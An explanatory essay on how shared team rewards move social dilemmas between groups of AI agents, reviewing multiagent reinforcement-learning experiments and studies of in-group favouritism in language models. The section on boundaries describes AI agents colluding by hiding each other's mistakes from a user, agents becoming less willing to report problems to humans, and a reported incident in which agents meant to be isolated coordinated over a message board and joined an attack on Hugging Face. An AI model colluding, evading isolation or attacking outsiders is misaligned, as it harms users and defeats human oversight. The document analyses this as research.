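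The reward used to train some commercial products isn't public. Zhang found that OpenAI and Anthropic describe several agents working in parallel in their documents on the Codex app and Claude Code, but don't disclose whether they use reinforcement learning to train agents to coordinate. We therefore can't infer from how these agents divide up work that they were trained on a team reward.

### Where the boundaries fall

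A team reward covers a particular set of agents, and a dilemma can remain at the boundary between those agents and others outside the set. Avalon-M1 has no such boundary inside the organization. Some specialists came to lead others during training, but a leader and the agents outside its sub-team still received the same reward.

Developers of larger teams have a reason to reward each sub-team separately, because credit assignment is easier in small groups. By the formula above, the effect of one agent's choice is about 1.2 times the standard deviation produced by its team-mates in a team of four, but only 0.6 times in a team of twelve. Dividing twelve agents into three separately rewarded teams of four therefore makes lazy agents easier to detect, but it can also move the conflict to the boundaries between teams by creating the dilemma described earlier, in which a contributor gives up 10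 and its own group receives only 8.

Agents from different developers normally share no training reward, since each developer trains its own agents, but they may still have to work together. Zhang mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 offers an early version of Claw Groups, a feature that coordinates agents from several companies. Any shared payoffs between such agents would have to come from their instructions or from a contract between their users. If each agent instead favours its own developer's agents, the developers' groups can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, just as two companies can.

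Agents that serve different users may have the same weights and training but opposed tasks. One copy of a model may bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. If each serves its user faithfully, the agents will face any prisoner's dilemma that their users face.

The agents may also compete for computing capacity. Jha and colleagues note that an agent that writes long outputs can delay its team-mates, because they all use the same server. They limit these delays by splitting each agent's output into short requests. A team reward gives agents some reason to avoid causing delays, since a team-mate who has to wait may not finish the task. An agent working for a different user would not have this reason.

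The last boundary lies between a set of agents and the people their actions affect. Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents but harms outsiders. Suppose two agents check each other's work for a user. "Cooperating" means keeping quiet about the other's mistakes, "defecting" means reporting them, and the rewards are those in the running table. If the developer rewards each agent for its own score, both report, and the user learns about the mistakes. If the developer gives them a team reward, both keep quiet. The team reward removes the agents' prisoner's dilemma but harms the user, as the three firms' merger harmed their customers. Like the user, the prosecutor in Tucker's story benefits from the dilemma, because it gets the prisoners to confess.

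A developer can reduce this risk by basing the team reward on whether the work is correct. A reviewer then has a reason to point out mistakes to its team-mates, because uncorrected mistakes lower the whole team's reward. In Avalon-M1, where rewards depended on task results, the share of attempts that included a review of another agent's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent during training.

But this gives agents no reason to report problems to anyone outside the team. Zarov and colleagues found that their agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, yet became less likely to report to humans in two of three test scenarios. They suspect this is because training never rewarded outside reporting, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. They plan to try rewarding it, which would make the agents' payoffs depend partly on whether people outside the team find out about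 a problem.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents coordinated, but this does not establish that they shared payoffs, since each may have expected the others to help with its own task.

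## Experiments with AI agents in groups

Experiments with AI agents can separate shared rewards from a sense of group membership, which usually occur together among people. Researchers can train agents on a shared reward without giving them any concept of a group, or tell language models that they belong to a group without giving them a shared reward.

### Thirty learning agents in teams

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into teams and had them play prisoner's dilemmas against random opponents. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by *c* and raised the other player's by *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, every payoff is 1 lower than in the running table.

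Each agent was a small neural network. It saw only which team its opponent belonged to, not what the opponent had done. It then chose an action and learned from its own team's average payoff. Opponents were equally likely to come from any team, so with five teams an agent met a team-mate 20 per cent of the time.

 Radke and colleagues calculated when cooperation pays for an agent that doesn't know its opponent's team. Let ν be the chance that the opponent is a team-mate. By their calculation, cooperating with a team-mate gains (*b* − *c*)/2, because the two players split the net benefit, while cooperating with an outsider loses *c*. Cooperation therefore pays if ν(*b* − *c*)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)*c*, which simplifies to

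ν ≥ 2*c*/(*b* + *c*).

With *c* = 1, the threshold is 2/3 when *b* = 2 and 1/3 when *b* = 5. With five teams of six, ν is 0.2, which is below both thresholds, so under the formula, agents should defect in both cases.

The trained agents quickly learned to cooperate with team-mates in both cases. They defected on outsiders when *b* was 2, but cooperated with them when *b* was 5. Other team sizes gave similar results. When *b* was 5 or 10, agents in teams of every tested size from 2 to 15 earned about as much as they did when all 30 shared one reward, although according to the formula, agents should have defected in seven of these twelve cases.

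However, the formula is not quite the right test, because it splits the gain from helping a team-mate between two players but assigns the whole cost of helping an outsider to one. The actual team reward divides both by the size of the team, so the condition should be ν ≥ *c*/*b*. With five teams and *b* = 5, that threshold is 0.2, and an agent that couldn't identify its opponent would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

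But these agents could identify their opponents' teams. Cooperating with a team-mate raises the team's total by *b* − *c*, and cooperating with an outsider lowers it by *c*, however large *b* is. An agent that maximizes its team's reward should therefore cooperate with every team-mate and defect on every outsider. The agents did this when *b* was 2, so sharing rewards had moved the dilemma to the boundary between teams. When *b* was 5, their rewards still favored defecting on outsiders, but the agents didn't defect on them.

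### Why did they cooperate with outsiders?

Radke and colleagues compare this behaviour to reciprocity between human groups. But an agent can't repay cooperation or punish defection if it can't see or remember what its opponents did.

Radke and colleagues found the same pattern with 25 agents in five teams in their later study of credo, which mixes an agent's own reward with those of its team and the population. They suggest that team rewards vary less and that games with team-mates strongly reinforce cooperation. Each agent uses one network for all opponents, so what it learns about team-mates could carry over to outsiders.

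The payoffs partly support this explanation. When *b* is 5, cooperating with a team-mate raises the team's total by 4, and cooperating with an outsider lowers it by 1. When *b* is 2, cooperating with a team-mate raises the total by only 1, and cooperating with an outsider still lowers it by 1, so the payoffs give weaker support to any habit learned with team-mates.

A larger benefit also makes it harder to detect that helping outsiders lowers the team's payoff. Suppose all six members of a team play outsiders and everyone chooses at random. One member's cooperation lowers the team's average payoff by 1/6 whether *b* is 2 or 5, but the average varies more from game to game when *b* is 5. An agent would then need about five times as many games to detect the loss as reliably as when *b* is 2. This could delay defection, but the variation shrinks once the other agents settle on a policy, so the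 variation doesn't explain why defection never takes over.

Teams of two are harder to explain. With 15 such teams, an agent meets its team-mate in only one game in 15. If *b* were 5 and the agent treated everyone alike, cooperating would gain its team 4 points in that game but lose 1 point in each of the other 14. The net loss of 10 means that feedback from all its games would favour defection. Yet these teams also earned about as much as agents that shared with everyone, so strong feedback from team-mates can't be the whole explanation.

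Another possibility is that the agents wrongly attribute the effects of each other's learning to their own choices. If many of them become more cooperative at the same time, each agent's rewards rise because of what the others do, but its learning algorithm may credit its own cooperation. Researchers could test the carry-over explanation by giving each agent a separate network for each opposing team. If cooperation with outsiders then disappeared, the shared network was probably responsible.

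These agents had networks with only two hidden layers of 200 units, and they started with no knowledge of teams or dilemmas. A large language model has been trained on text about both and may distinguish team-mates from outsiders immediately, so we shouldn't expect it to be generous to outsiders just because these agents were.

### When partial sharing earns more than full sharing

Both studies also used Cleanup, a simulated world with an orchard and a river. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Selfish agents leave the cleaning to others, so few apples grow.

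In the credo study, six agents formed three teams of two. Radke and colleagues trained the agents eight times with each of 21 mixtures of individual, team and population reward. The table gives the average reward per agent for four of these mixtures.

| Weight on own reward | Weight on team average | Weight on population average | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
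| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Two of the mixtures with incomplete sharing earned at least 30 per cent more than full sharing. Incentives can't explain this, because fully sharing agents all receive the population's average and would each have preferred 305.5 to 230.3. They could also have taken the same actions as the agents that earned 305.5, since only the training rewards differed. They must have failed to learn a better way of working together.

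In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned the river and two picked just over 700 apples each. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. Two cleaners were enough, so two of the four under full sharing were unnecessary.

The rewards may explain why these surplus cleaners didn't switch to picking. Under full sharing, an apple is worth 1/6 of a point to every agent, so a cleaner already receives a steady reward from the pickers' apples and gets no extra credit for picking one itself. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, an apple is worth 1/3 of a point to the agent that picks it and 2/15 to each of the others. An agent that tries picking therefore gets a clearer signal that picking is useful, but still benefits enough from the others' apples to make cleaning worthwhile.

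Too much self-interest brings the original problem back. When agents gave their own reward a weight of 0.4 and their team's a weight of 0.6, they did less than two agents' worth of cleaning in a typical run, and the main pickers collected only a little over 400 apples each.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Four agents picking 600 apples each would give an average of 400, not 305.5, so some of the other runs were presumably much less successful. Choosing the best of 21 mixtures also tends to exaggerate how good that mixture is. But four of the five best mixtures gave the team's reward a weight of at least 0.6, so the result is less likely to be due to chance alone.

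The advantage of partial sharing may come from this learning method rather than from the game, so it doesn't show that groups need some selfishness. Radke and colleagues attribute the problem with full sharing to credit assignment, so a method that estimates each agent's contribution might let fully sharing agents do just as well.

The earlier team experiments also show that a group can do well while conflict remains between the teams within it. When Radke and colleagues trained three teams of two on team rewards, two teams typically supplied one cleaner each, while both members of the third team picked apples. The third team was free-riding, like the four agents who stayed out of the merger in the earlier example. The six agents together still earned more than six agents that shared all their rewards.

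### How much reward can agents keep?

With a payoff table, we can calculate the largest share of their own reward that players can keep without bringing the dilemma back. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates this share for simulated worlds too complicated for such a table.

The agents first trained on their own rewards, which often produced selfish behaviour. The share of its own reward that each agent kept was then gradually reduced. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total observed. The selfish start was deliberate, because if agents can escape it, their cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

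Two of the worlds had seven agents each. One was a version of Cleanup. In the other, Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once an agent picks its last apple. Groups of up to four selfish agents preserved the patches, but groups of five to seven depleted them.

| | Commons Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share each agent can keep | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
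| Same limit as a weight on each other agent's reward (α) | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

With seven agents, full sharing means each agent keeps only 1/7, or about 0.14, of its own reward. The agents could keep roughly twice that much and still cooperate. The second row converts the estimates into sharing weights. Agents had to value another agent's apple between a third and a half as much as their own. The best mixture in the credo study gave each of the other agents a weight of 0.4, which is consistent with these estimates.

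In Commons Harvest, the total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 0.33 and 540 when they kept 0.29. In Cleanup, it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 0.33 to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. The researchers ran five trials at each level and counted a total as significantly lower if its p-value was below 0.1. The p-value for Cleanup at 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have put both worlds in the same range.

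These estimates depend on how well the agents learn, as well as on their incentives. In Commons Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected fewer apples in total than one agent trained alone. All seven would have received more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh harvested. Newly trained groups whose agents kept the estimated share of their own rewards did better than groups with a team reward, probably because keeping more of their own rewards made it easier for agents to learn which actions had earned them.

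A third world, Externality Mushrooms, shows how a learning problem can look like a social dilemma. Eating a red mushroom gives an agent 1 point. Eating a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. Agents that started training together mostly ate red mushrooms, and all of them did badly.

Sharing rewards didn't raise the total, although this situation seems to call for it. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better by eating green ones, because it benefits later when others eat the new ones. Agents discovered this only when the researchers started with one agent and added the others gradually. The agents that ate red mushrooms were harming themselves as well as each other, and sharing rewards couldn't fix that.

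All these methods require someone to know every agent's reward, which may be unrealistic when different developers build the agents. The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) have no team reward, and they can see what other agents do but not what rewards those agents receive. Each agent uses its own rewards to estimate how well the others are doing. In the experiments, these estimates could replace the true rewards in some cases but not in others. One risk is that an agent that values apples highly will overestimate what an apple is worth to an agent that doesn't.

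### Language models in arbitrary groups

Experiments with language models usually describe a game in a prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. They can show how a model responds to payoffs, labels and instructions, but not which training rewards made it respond that way.

Without any groups, recent models often play as standard theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, and all six defected throughout when they played once under the original rules. Contracts that transferred payoffs between players were among the most effective remedies for defection. The models could therefore respond to shared payoffs when an agreement created them, but it remains an open question whether a group label could have a similar effect without an agreement.

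In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each simulated society usually had eight agents, all running on the same model, in two groups with meaningless names such as "Blue" and "Gold". Over ten rounds, agents repeatedly divided 10 points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Chen then gave the agents one-off choices, with or without the group labels and the record of earlier rounds.

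The agent had to give all 10 points away in one version and could keep some in the other. The table shows how many more points the label led agents to give to the member than to the outsider, and how much the record of earlier rounds added.

| Model | Label, when giving was free | Label, when giving was costly | Added by the record, when giving was costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
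| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Among the OpenAI models that favoured their group when giving was free, the typical effect of the label fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving left the agent with less. The wording of the task caused part of the original effect. With GPT-4.1 mini, deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing divisions from more than half to a quarter.

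The record of earlier rounds mattered more once giving left the giver with less. It also affected how agents treated strangers who carried a group's label but had never played. When Chen gave the candidates new names and hid their labels, favouritism almost disappeared, because agents could no longer connect the candidates with anything in the record.

#### Loyalty or imitation?

Chen replaced the real record with invented ones to find out what agents were learning from it. Agents usually favoured their own group when the invented record showed each group favouring itself. Favouritism nearly vanished when the record showed everyone dividing the points evenly. When it showed the agent's own group favouring outsiders, all the models favoured outsiders too.

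Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to what they had seen, not showing attachment to their group. The reversal is strong evidence for this, since an agent attached to its group should still have favoured it. But conformity doesn't explain all of their behaviour. When a particular member had given the agent little and a particular outsider had given it a lot, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, even though members had otherwise favoured their own groups. The four smallest models still gave more to the member.

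Whether some recent models split the points evenly also depended on what they had seen. GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the ordinary experiment. Since all the agents in a society ran on the same model, Astra's agents saw only even divisions and had no favouritism to copy. When shown an invented record in which groups favoured themselves, Astra gave members 5.6 more points than outsiders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacted similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, giving members only 0.8 more points than outsiders.

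A developer who tests a model only with copies of itself could therefore miss how it behaves among agents that already take sides, and how quickly the group boundary can move. Chen assigned agents to a new group and had them choose between strangers from their old and new groups. Fourteen of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the new group, although few agents had wanted to move when offered a free choice.

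The results for smaller models depend partly on how Chen worded the task. A plain-prose prompt removed the record's effect on GPT-4.1 mini, while nine stronger models showed a clear effect under every wording.

This design can show whom agents favour and why, but a model might behave differently if helping outsiders made everyone better off. Like the experiments in which people divide a fixed sum, it can't show a dilemma moving between groups.

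#### When the other group is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied how they described the outsiders. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent choose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Giving one recipient more points always meant giving the other fewer, but the rate of exchange varied between versions of the task.

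When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, this favouritism disappeared and the agents divided points more evenly. The possible payoffs were the same, so the change came from the description. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a norm of treating humans fairly that the models learned in training. The prompts don't show how the models learned this norm, and no humans received the points.

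The agents divided points between others and had nothing to lose themselves. Chen's results suggest that the favouritism among AI agents might have been weaker if they could have kept some of the points. It's less clear whether they would still have treated humans evenly.

### A group goal in the prompt

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a dilemma between groups. Two teams of three played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent in a tournament ran on the same small model, and Tonini and Galke compared three kinds of tournament:

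- Everyone played everyone, and each agent's goal was a high personal score.
- Agents played only outsiders, and their goal was a high group score.
- Everyone played everyone, and agents had both goals.

The table shows how often agents cooperated.

| Model | Personal goal | Group goal, outsiders only | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
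| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that repeated play and competition between groups can together produce more cooperation than either does alone. The results for two of the three models fit this conclusion. Cogito's results don't, but it also did worst on questions about the game's rules and state, so its choices may not reflect the payoffs.

The comparison is hard to interpret because agents met team-mates only in the tournament with both goals, where two of each agent's five opponents were team-mates. An agent that always cooperated with team-mates and never with outsiders would cooperate 40 per cent of the time if all matches were equally long. The cooperation rates for Qwen3 and Phi-4 could therefore rise even if neither model cooperated more with outsiders. Tonini and Galke found that most of the increase came from matches within teams.

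In the opening round of each match, the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team. Qwen3 cooperated in 39 per cent of these rounds when agents had both goals, compared with 27 per cent when they had only a personal goal. For Phi-4, the figures were 43 and 29 per cent. The opponent had a 40 per cent chance of being a team-mate, so the higher rates may not reflect greater generosity to strangers.

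An agent that cares only about its team's total in that round can have reason to cooperate with an opponent whose team it doesn't know, even if it would defect on a known outsider. If the opponent cooperates, cooperating rather than defecting gains the team 1 when the opponent is a team-mate and loses it 2 when the opponent is an outsider, an average loss of 0.8. If the opponent defects, cooperating gains the team 3 with a team-mate and loses it 1 with an outsider, an average gain of 0.6. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the opponent is less than about 43 per cent likely to cooperate.

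A clearer test would tell agents in the opening round that their opponent is an outsider. It would also need to separate the team label from the shared goal, because Tonini and Galke's prompts told team-mates to pursue a common score. An agent could follow this instruction without identifying with its team.

These tournaments also don't show how a model trained on a team reward would treat outsiders. To find out, researchers could train language models in teams, then pair them with both former team-mates and agents from other teams in a prisoner's dilemma whose prompt gives no group goal. If the models cooperated with former team-mates and defected against everyone else, training would have moved the dilemma to the team's boundary.
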